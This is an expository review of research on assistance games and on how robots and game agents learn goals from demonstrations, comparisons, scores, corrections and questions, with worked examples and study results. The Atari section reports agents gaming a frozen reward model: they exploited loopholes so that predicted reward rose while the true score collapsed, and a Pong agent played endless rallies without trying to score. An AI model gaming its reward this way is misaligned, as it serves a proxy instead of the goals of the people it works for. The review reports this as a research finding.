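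For any θ, making one of each leads to a total of 51, making two paperclips leads to 92θ, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore the best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting alone would have no reason to make one of each unless θ were exactly 0.5. So expert demonstrations, which most inverse reinforcement learning assumes, are not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects them.

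Teaching has a small effect in this example. It changes what the person does for only 11% of the possible values of θ and raises the average total from 69 to about 69.3. Teaching can matter more when the person has several things to show. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learned from one demonstrated route across a grid and then had to find its own way from a random starting point. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator also visited the second-best area. Across 500 random rewards, instructive demonstrations led to better results on every measure.

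The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, but few owners know this about their own robots. It taught best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes, because a robot that expects its teacher to act perfectly or at random can rule out fewer possible rewards.

### Asking, waiting and keeping options open

Many systems learn a reward first and then act on it. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that an assistant should learn and act in a single process. In their main example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy, without knowing which filling she wants. It can make the crust, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling once she is free. A system that had to finish learning before it acted could only wait for her or guess.

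An assistant that learns while it acts can also choose its questions better. Suppose a robot finds a chipped bowl in the dishwasher. Throwing the bowl away is worth 1 if the owner wants it gone and −10 if she wants to keep it. Leaving it on the counter is worth 0, and interrupting her to ask subtracts 0.1. If the probability that she wants it gone is 60%, throwing it away is worth −3.4 on average and asking is worth 0.5. The robot should ask whenever that probability is between 10% and 99%. It only needs to ask about bowls it finds, whereas a system that asks all its questions in advance has to guess which ones will matter.

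Shah and colleagues show that learning a reward by asking questions is an assistance game with two restrictions: the principal only communicates, and all the communication comes before the assistant acts. Removing these restrictions can't lower the best reward the pair could achieve, but it may not raise it either, for example when a few questions at the start would tell the assistant all it needs to know about the goal. A designer can also let a reward learner stop and ask again halfway through the job, which effectively makes it an assistant.

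The argument for asking before doing something irreversible has some general support. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that a system can recover from any mistake. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) drops that assumption. It proves that, in its setting, an algorithm can avoid catastrophe by asking for help while the average reward it loses per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trained an assistant in a game, lists, among the drawbacks of RLHF, that it discourages clarifying questions.

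### Turning two players into one

Finding a good policy for the assistant looks hard because the best action for the assistant and the best action for the principal depend on each other. The problem becomes simpler if the designer fixes the principal's policy, a rule for how she acts given θ and the history. She is then part of the environment, and her actions can in principle be predicted, if only as probabilities.

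The remaining problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that can't see everything that matters. The hidden part of the state is θ and anything the principal remembers. Her actions serve as observations. The assistant starts with a probability for each value of θ, updates these by Bayes' rule after each of her actions, and picks its own actions by looking ahead to the rewards and to what it may learn. Its actions can include asking questions, which tend to produce useful observations.

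Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result for finding the best pair of policies. They imagined a coordinator who gives both players their policies before the principal sees θ. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP, and its number of hidden states is the number of ordinary states times the number of possible values of θ, so a kitchen with 1,000 arrangements and three possible wants has 3,000. There is a best pair in which the assistant uses only the current state and its probabilities for θ, and the principal uses those and θ itself. This result describes the best the two could do with perfect coordination, but nobody can program the principal to follow her policy.

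### Mistaking a person for a teacher

A designer who assumes a fixed policy for the principal has to choose the right one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two simple models of human behavior. A literal person does what is best for the task, while a pedagogic person acts to inform whoever is watching.

Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. A person who is happy with both takes either route equally often if she is literal, but always crosses the grass if she is pedagogic, to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers that probability to 33%. If it assumes she is teaching, it lowers it to zero, which would be a serious mistake if she was only walking home.

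Milli and Dragan proved that this kind of mistake is never better than the opposite one, whatever the task. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the robots that assume each of them, and U for how well a pair does. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would.

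They then tested both robots on recordings of 60 people moving through grids of coloured tiles, where each of three colours could be safe or deduct points. Some participants played only for their own points. The experimenters told the others that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. When people were not teaching, the literal robot worked out which colours were safe significantly more accurately than the pedagogic robot. It was also slightly more accurate when people were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

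One reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But these differences explained only part of the gap, and giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse for inferring their goals. It may predict common actions well but be wrong about which goal makes an action more likely, and inference depends only on which goal makes the action more likely.

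The participants thought they were teaching another person, so people who know they are teaching a robot may act differently. Still, the results fit the paperclip example well. Literal robots did best when people were teaching, so designers can encourage owners to teach without assuming that they will.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that inferring a reward even slightly wrong can lead an assistant to do harm. It instead builds on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Such an assistant might clear the way to every cupboard, but it would have no particular reason to put the mugs in the one the person prefers.

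### People who are still finding out what they like

The standard game also assumes that the principal knows θ. But an owner who has just moved in may need to try a few cupboards before she knows where she wants the mugs. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options, such as slot machines, whose average rewards the chooser can learn only by trying them. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to use, and only the person experiences the reward.

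If she knew what she wanted and suggested the best option more often than any other, the robot could use whichever one she had suggested most. It would make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long they worked together. If she is still learning what she wants, the same rule can fail permanently. She might try the best cupboard on a day when it happens to be awkward, then go back to the one she knows. The robot assumes she prefers the familiar cupboard and keeps using it, so she never discovers her mistake. A better robot would sometimes use other cupboards, less and less often, so that she could find out.

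Chan and colleagues simulated a person choosing among four options over 50 rounds, and tested five ways she might learn what she wanted. A robot with the right model of how she learned helped in all four cases where her strategy left room for improvement. A robot that assumed she already knew what she wanted left her worse off than having no robot in four of the five cases.

The best learners were not always the easiest to help. One simulated person stuck with an option after a reward and switched at random after a failure. This strategy is poor, but each choice shows whether the previous one earned a reward. With help, she earned 3.5 fewer rewards than she would have by always choosing the best option, close to the shortfall of 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy.

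Simple programs simulated all these people, and the robot's training used a correct or deliberately incorrect copy of those programs. The study's first author later wrote in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and that it isn't obvious how to build people's learning into practical algorithms. The author also thought that a test with real human data, even in a toy setting, would have made the paper much stronger.

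### Several people with different wants

With several principals, there is no longer a single reward that everyone shares. A designer has to decide how to combine the principals' rewards, for example by adding them up, and people may then gain by misleading the robot. A housemate who slightly prefers the top shelf and expects to be outvoted might demonstrate as if no other shelf were acceptable.

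Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, applied Allan Gibbard's classic theorem about voting. If people care much more about what the robot will do later than about the demonstration itself, a deterministic robot must either choose between only two possible outcomes or let one person decide in order to give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

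Fickinger and colleagues also offer a partial reply. Someone who fakes a preference in a demonstration has to live with the result for a while. In their model, people take turns choosing among options, and the robot then makes one choice by majority. If everyone's favourite is worth at most 1 and beats their next best by more than 0.1, more than 20 choices each are enough to make honest choices the best strategy, though that is a lot of demonstrating for one decision by the robot. Honest choices also reveal only what each person likes best, not how much they would mind the alternatives, so the robot can still pick an option that two people barely prefer and a third strongly dislikes.

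### What learning together can guarantee

Solving these games takes a great deal of computation. Planning in a POMDP is hard even with a simple θ, and it gets harder if the person is still learning, because the robot then needs probabilities over what she currently believes she wants. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by the bandit study's first author, concludes that formalisms of this kind were too hard to apply directly to large models, and that RLHF became the default in a much cruder form. Developers can train a neural network to act as an assistant, but rewarding good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the network tracks its uncertainty about θ.

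*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the person sees what she currently wants and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her wants may change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins. The two start without a shared language, so her actions must earn reward and also become signals the assistant can interpret.

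The target for the algorithms is a share 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would earn. Over T rounds, any shortfall below that target grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the guaranteed bound on the shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds grows 16-fold. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that turns sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the bound.

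No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% with a shortfall that fades at a reasonable rate, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. To see why, suppose an owner has three gestures and the robot has many routines, each of which would satisfy some of her possible wants. The pair has to choose three routines that together satisfy as many wants as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63% of the best possible result is computationally intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, so many actual games may be easier.

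A second impossibility result applies when wants can change in response to what the pair has done. Suppose there are three possible wants and two signals, and the assistant earns 1 for guessing the want and 0 otherwise. A fixed code that ignores the rarest want is right in at least two thirds of the rounds. An adversary who picks each want after studying the pair's past play can keep them from being right more than half the time. The pair then scores at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code, however long they play. Real owners aren't adversaries, though their wants may well shift in response to what an assistant does.

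These guarantees depend on strong assumptions about both players. The person, too, has to follow an algorithm, in which she works out a good joint plan from her past wants, plays her half, and changes the plan only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant also observes more than in the original game. The paper's abstract mentions only the person's actions, but in the model the assistant sees the reward after every round as well. It learns by trying responses to each of her actions and tracking the rewards, so an owner would have to supply a score each time, or the robot would need some other way to measure the reward. The results don't cover a long task with one fixed want, such as learning how a particular owner likes her kitchen. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case for future work.

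## Robots and game agents: kinds of feedback tested side by side

Experiments with robots and game agents can test these theories directly. A researcher can train one learner with demonstrations and another with comparisons, then observe how each behaves. In many of these experiments, the teacher is a program with access to the true reward, so thousands of judgements are easy to collect and the results are easy to check. Studies with human teachers are smaller, often with fewer than twenty people, and people make different mistakes from the programs used in their place.

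### Six kinds of feedback from a simulated teacher

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of them, a body such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer learns to move. In one, a robot arm sweeps an object into place, and the other three involve driving in traffic. The researchers trained expert policies on each environment's true reward, recorded them at many stages of training, and cut the recordings into segments of up to 50 steps. From these segments they generated datasets of about 10,000 items for each kind of feedback.

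| Feedback | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and gives each segment a score from 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picks the segment with the higher total reward, and skips pairs that are nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Resets the simulator to the start of a segment, lets several experts continue from there and keeps the best run |
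| Correction | Pairs that expert run with the original segment, if the expert did better |
| Description | Groups similar moments together and reports the average reward of each group |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the group with the higher average reward |

The experiment trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy on that model. The feedback therefore varied, but the policy always optimised a scalar reward. For ratings and descriptions, the reward model learned to predict the number itself. For the other four kinds, it learned to predict choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating a demonstration as a choice of the expert's run over random behaviour.

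The two descriptive kinds generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best in the swimmer environment. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some policies did as well as the experts, but in other environments, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", the policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

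Descriptions probably did so well because the teacher was a program. Each one gives the average true reward for a group of nearly identical moments, so 10,000 of them together approximate the reward function. A person would have to put a number on a particular combination of joint angles and forces, and the researchers acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect. The same number of items can also take very different amounts of work. A person could make 10,000 comparisons in about 11 hours at four seconds each, but demonstrating a gallop joint by joint 10,000 times would be impractical. When the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, performance dropped less with comparisons than with ratings or descriptions.

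The researchers also simulated mistakes by adding random noise to the rewards used to generate the feedback. A rating of 7 might become a 5 or an 8, and a comparison flips if the noise changes which segment scores higher, so close comparisons flip most often. Descriptions were the most robust to noise. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the final policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from overfitting to small differences. The noise in demonstrations was less realistic because the researchers added it to the recorded positions and movements afterwards, whereas a person whose hand slips has to continue from wherever the robot ends up.

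Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections generally matched the true reward least, yet in the humanoid environment, demonstrations led to nearly expert policies. This fits the theory, since many different rewards can make the same behaviour best. In the ant environment, reward models were accurate but the policies were poor, so a reward model's accuracy is not enough to judge the feedback that trained it.

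Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of the six reward models, and in one version gave more weight to the more certain ones. The combination matched the best single kind in an environment with a running "cheetah", but did no better than the average single kind for the two-legged walker. In a preliminary trial with the cheetah, corrections were the weakest kind, and every pair without them did better than either of its members alone. Simple averaging gives poor feedback the same weight as good feedback, so adding another kind can make the result worse.

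### Misjudging how reliable the teacher is

In the choice formula, β measures how reliably a person picks the best option. Designers often set it to the same value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when that value is wrong.

Suppose the owner wants her mugs out of a toddler's reach but puts one on the second shelf by mistake. With the rewards from the earlier mug example, a robot that assumes β = 0.3 gives the toddler explanation a probability of 28%, and one that assumes β = 1 gives it 11%. If the robot assumes β = 3, which describes a nearly faultless teacher, the probability falls to about 0.2%, and the robot would need a lot more evidence to raise it again. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as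 the assumed β rises. If the teacher makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes, so underestimating β mostly just makes the robot less confident.

In their simulations in small grid worlds, overestimating β also did much more harm than underestimating it. To calibrate β, the simulated teacher gave 20 pieces of feedback about goals the robot already knew, and the robot estimated β from the teacher's mistakes. This worked about as well as knowing the true value. Calibration also helped when the teacher was biased towards immediate rewards, but not when the teacher was too optimistic about what would happen.

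The most informative kind of feedback also depended on β. With the same β for both, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons when the teacher was reliable, but less when the teacher was unreliable. An unreliable demonstrator chooses almost at random among all possible routes, many of which reveal little about the goal. In a comparison, the robot can select two routes that are both relevant to the goal. This qualifies Jeon and colleagues' earlier finding that demonstrations are the best place to start, since their simulated person never made a mistake.

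The researchers then ran a user study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five supplied reward functions. Calibration improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. However, the researchers had deliberately made demonstrating difficult by using controls that slipped. The study therefore shows that a robot benefits from knowing which kind of feedback is less reliable, but not whether demonstrations are usually less reliable than comparisons.

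### Comparisons and demonstrations in Atari games

Video games provided some of the first evidence that comparisons could teach a neural network complex behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF to train agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks without showing them the true reward. While the agent practised, a judge compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. Human judges took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task.

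The method can teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. In under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 questions.

Christiano and colleagues also tested comparisons against scores. In one version, a program gave the reward model the exact total reward of each clip, and in the other it indicated only which of two clips had the higher total. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though two exact scores contain more information than a comparison. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varied greatly, which made the scores hard for the reward model to predict. In the Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. So a score can be a poor training signal even when it is exact. The researchers also found that people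 could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

Comparisons are only useful if the agent does something worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that moves at random hardly ever reaches anything worth points, so a judge has little reason to prefer one attempt to another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by adding demonstrations from an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate the tester, then improved by reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons based on the game score.

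| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations to comparisons |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Large benefit; the agent made no progress with comparisons alone |
| Hero | Large benefit; without demonstrations, extra comparisons did not help |
| Q*bert | Large benefit; 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations beat 6,800 without |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | Possibly some harm |
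| Enduro | Harm, probably because the tester played relatively badly |

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, made a significant difference, and half worked about as well as the full set. The tester's four games of Beamrider took roughly 45 minutes to play, while answering all 6,800 comparisons would take six to nine hours at the speed of the earlier judges. Comparing these times is not entirely fair, because the demonstrator had to be an expert and the judges didn't.

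With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agent also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and it eventually played better than a human in Pong and Enduro. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the imitating agent never practised in the game, while the others did so for 50 million steps. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously harmed performance unless the researchers also trained the reward model on the demonstrations, automatically marking clips of the tester as better than clips of the agent. The same method harmed performance in Breakout, because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball behind it.

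Both teams found that the judge has to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a successful reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent found loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its true score collapsed. In Pong, an agent trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless rallies. Fresh comparisons can correct this over-optimisation because they cover the agent's new behaviour.

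### How people compare two clips

Replacing the program with human judges made the results less predictable. In the 2017 experiments, 5,500 human answers about an Atari game often worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. The judges made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace. Each of these human results comes from a single training run, so luck could explain some of the differences.

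But people sometimes taught better than the program. In Enduro, a racing game, the program rewarded only what raised the score, and an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car. Human judges rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true score. In the ant task, the judges followed an instruction to prefer an upright body, which also helped.

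The same habit could also harm training. The judges for Ibarz and colleagues tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the reward model then trapped the agent in repetitive movements that led nowhere. Human judges produced better results than the program only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The low score in Montezuma's Revenge partly reflects a difference between what the judges wanted and what the researchers measured, because the judges penalised the character's death and the game score does not.

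These judges were told to consider only the outcome visible in each clip. Similarly, the usual reward model assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare regret, which is how much less reward a clip's behaviour earns than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

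For example, suppose a dishwasher robot earns 1 for putting a mug away and loses 0.1 for every second it takes. In one five-second clip, it walks straight towards a distant cupboard but doesn't reach it, for a total of −0.5. In another, it starts at the cupboard, fumbles for five seconds and then puts the mug away, for a total of 0.5. It could have finished in one second and earned 0.9, so the regret in this clip is 0.4, compared with 0 in the first. If β is 1, a person who compares totals would prefer the second clip with a probability of about 73%, while a person who compares regret would prefer the first with a probability of about 60%.

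Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's real choices better than total reward did, and that rewards learned with the regret model led to behaviour that fitted people's goals better. Simulated judges usually compare total reward, so they can miss this difference. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* also tested a measure based on regret, but in the walking and running tasks it almost coincided with total reward, so the difference hardly mattered there.

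Designers can change a preference model to fit how people choose, or try to influence people to choose as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach in three human studies. The researchers showed people the total reward or regret for each clip, trained them to use one of these measures, or changed the wording of the question. All three significantly shifted people's choices towards the intended model. Showing people the total reward or regret requires knowing the true reward, so it is mainly useful as a test of what is possible. Training people and rewording the question don't require this, so designers could use them in practice.

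### Demonstrating with a keyboard

Demonstrations are harder for people to give than comparisons. A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer, and even a skilled demonstrator may not show what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drive.

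One method starts with a demonstration and then asks the person to compare pairs of movements that the robot selects. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. Three demonstrations worked better than one in a moon-landing game and, early on, in a driving task. They worked worse for a robot arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce, because three poor demonstrations can make the robot assign a higher probability to the wrong reward than one does.

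Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. They steered its gripper with a keyboard. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot practised in simulation with each learned reward. The participants then watched it perform in a new layout and rated the result.

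Participants judged that the system with comparisons did the task significantly better, and significantly more of them would choose it for a similar task. Many had struggled with the keyboard. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the target, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in the test layout.

Bıyık and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated person. The clear difference with real people therefore suggests how much the simulation overestimated human demonstrations. But the study can't separate the limits of demonstrations from the limits of the keyboard, and people might have done better by guiding the arm with their hands. The researchers also told participants what the robot should do, so the study tested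 how well people could convey a goal they were given, not their own preferences.

People did not find the system with comparisons significantly easier to use. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, for a total wait of 11 minutes, and one person found it hard to see the purpose of the questions. Some questions are hard because the options are too similar. A car learning how fast to merge might split the range of speeds in half and offer 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, which no passenger could tell apart.

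In a second study, Bıyık and colleagues tested a method that favours questions that would teach the robot a lot and that the person can probably answer with confidence. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and twelve about the real arm. They rated the new questions significantly easier than those from an older method. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the new questions. How much effort comparisons take and how much they teach therefore depend partly on which comparisons the robot asks for.

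### Asking for a better demonstration

A robot can also help people give demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to the laptop. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or wasn't thinking about it.

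Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to choose what the robot asks about. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It names one, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it assumes that the new demonstrations are reliable about that feature and the old ones were not.

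Twelve people tested three ways for a real robot arm to ask for demonstrations. The robot either asked without explanation, first showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person tried all three, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks with each method, plus some for practice. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements.

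The result improved by 0.021 when the robot's request included a short sentence naming the feature it needed to learn about. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation, and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned. These differences are statistically clear but small, about 4% of the range. The negative results are still notable, because neither more demonstrations of the same kind nor seeing the robot's mistakes helped.

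The main result combines the effect of the explanation with that of the special weighting, which the researchers used only when the robot had named a feature. The researchers also chose which feature the robot named in this study, so it was always the right one. In simulation, the robot had to find the neglected feature itself, and it learned faster than robots that asked about random features. However, the simulated demonstrators attended perfectly to whatever the robot asked about. The real participants all knew that the four features mattered, so the study doesn't show whether the method can distinguish neglect from indifference.

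### Corrections: when people step in, and what they change

The timing of a correction can reveal a preference, as well as its content. If an owner stops her robot as it carries a mug to the top shelf and moves the mug beside the kettle, she shows that she prefers the new path to the planned one. She also shows that she was willing to let the robot continue until then. Simulated corrections usually lack this evidence from timing. In the comparison of six kinds of feedback, for example, an expert redid each segment from the start.

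Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections from an existing dataset in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. Their method turns each correction into comparisons. It ranks each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the path the robot had planned. Before the intervention, it ranks each moment below the previous one, on the assumption that people step in when things have been getting worse. A network then learns values that fit these comparisons.

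Nobody can observe the participants' true values, so Wang and Fitzgerald used two indirect tests. The first checked whether the learned values identified where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons based on what people changed and comparisons based on timing alone both did well. In the second, a model used the learned values to predict how soon the person would intervene. Values learned from timing did best, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in the runs used to choose the model's settings, against about 1.2 seconds for values learned from what people changed. This is less surprising than timing's success in the first test, because the timing comparisons used in training already encode how close each moment is to the intervention.

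Using both sources worked well on both tests, but not significantly better than the best single source on either. The results also held for people whose corrections were not used to train the network, which suggests that different people's corrections have a lot in common. This may be partly because all participants supervised the same kind of task, and the method might transfer less well to preferences that differ between people, such as where the mugs go. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, so the study can't show whether a robot taught this way would need fewer corrections, or how corrections compare with the same amount of time spent on demonstrations or scores.

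## Role-based training in games and virtual worlds

A robot that learns from corrections normally relies on a rule from its designers for interpreting them. In role-based training, an assistant instead learns to interpret a partner's behaviour by playing thousands of games with a partner who knows the goal. This training still requires a scalar reward, but the finished assistant relies only on its partner for guidance. Three research programmes have trained agents in such roles in simulated worlds and then tested them with people. All three found clear benefits, but over different baselines: no assistant, an assistant trained only by imitation, or both.

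### Collecting fruit for someone else

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) argues for assistants that can learn from whatever a person happens to do. For example, when an owner teaches a robot to unload a dishwasher, pointing at the right drawer may work as well as a full demonstration.

Their games take place on a small grid, usually five squares by five, with ten objects of two kinds. In the final version these are lemons and plums. Two programs, a principal and an assistant, have ten time steps to collect all the objects of one kind, and only the principal can see which kind. Each object of the right kind adds a point to the pair's score, and each object of the wrong kind subtracts one. The researchers withhold the points until the game is over, so the assistant can't find out the right kind by trying one of each.

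Both players are neural networks with a memory of the game so far. They train together by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to. The researchers ran the first experiment twice, once with no penalty for the principal's moves and once with a penalty of 0.4 points per move. They tested the trained pairs on 100 new games.

| Players | Average score, free moves | Average score, costly moves |
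|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that can see the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

Two players can collect more than one player can, so a pair could outscore the principal alone even if the assistant learned nothing from its partner. The assistant without memory is a better baseline, because it adds a second player that can't remember what the principal did. When moves carried a penalty, the assistant without memory added 0.8 points and the full assistant added 2.4, so the other 1.6 depended on memory. The full assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, and in some games it learned the goal because the principal stayed still.

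In a separate experiment, the assistant learned to ask something like a question. The players moved along a short L-shaped track with a single object and could see only neighbouring squares. In half the games the assistant could also see whether to collect the object, so a principal that always signalled would often have wasted a move. For the other half, the pair developed a routine that nobody had programmed. The assistant moved into the principal's view, and the principal moved until it could see the object, then took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. The track allowed only eight different games, and the pair trained on all of them, so the experiment doesn't show that such questions carry over to new situations.

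The researchers did not train any assistant on scores or demonstrations from its user. Scores would have been a strong alternative here because there were only two possible goals. One accurate plus or minus after the first piece of fruit would have identified the right goal, and a wrong first guess would have lost one point.

### The private habits of training partners

Woodward and colleagues then replaced the artificial principal with people. Ten participants each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without, and were told which fruit to collect. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 alone. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than for the artificial principals, which scored 4.6 with their assistants and 3.9 alone.

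In 12% of the games with people, the assistant went after the wrong fruit. The remaining games averaged 4.7 points, so people and assistants worked together well when the assistant had the right goal. These averages imply that the wrong-fruit games averaged only about half a point, far less than people earned without help.

The researchers attribute the errors to co-adaptation, in which partners that train together develop habits that outsiders don't share. In one experiment, each pair tended to open every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs, so a person can't know what an opening move to the left means to a particular assistant. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a whole population of partners, so that it can't rely on habits shared with only one of them. They also note that an assistant can learn only from the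 kinds of behaviour that emerged in training. If no artificial principal ever hesitated over a piece of fruit, the assistant couldn't learn anything from a person's hesitation.

### Setters and solvers in a virtual playroom

Training on recordings of real people is another way to avoid private codes. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group recorded pairs of people playing in the "Playroom", a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture. One person, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around and typed an instruction. The other, the solver, carried it out. The group recorded 610,608 of these games, about two years of play.

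The solver had an easier task than the assistant in the fruit game, because the setter stated the goal in words. The solver still had to work out what the words referred to. In one game, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table, and the team counted this as a success.

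The team had a general argument for starting with demonstrations instead of human scores. If half of an agent's attempts succeed, each verdict of success or failure can provide up to one bit of information. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average falls to about 0.01 bits, because the verdict is nearly always the same. Comparisons between failures help somewhat, but progress may still stall. A standard result called the performance difference lemma shows why. It gives the gap between an expert's average reward and an agent's as

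gap = Σ over s of P*(s) × Σ over a of [π*(a|s) − π(a|s)] × Q(s, a),

where P*(s) is how often the expert is in situation s, π* and π are the probabilities with which the expert and the agent choose action a, and Q is the total reward the agent would get after that action. The gap depends on what the agent would do in the expert's situations. An unskilled agent rarely reaches those situations, so feedback on its own attempts says little about them. Demonstrations begin there.

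The team added training methods one at a time. Human raters watched recordings of the resulting agents acting as solvers and judged whether the agents had done what the setter asked.

| Training | Success as solver |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20% |
| The same, plus auxiliary tasks | 37% |
| The same, plus adversarial imitation | 47% |
| The same, plus recorded human setters during practice | 57% |
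| Human solvers | Over 90% |

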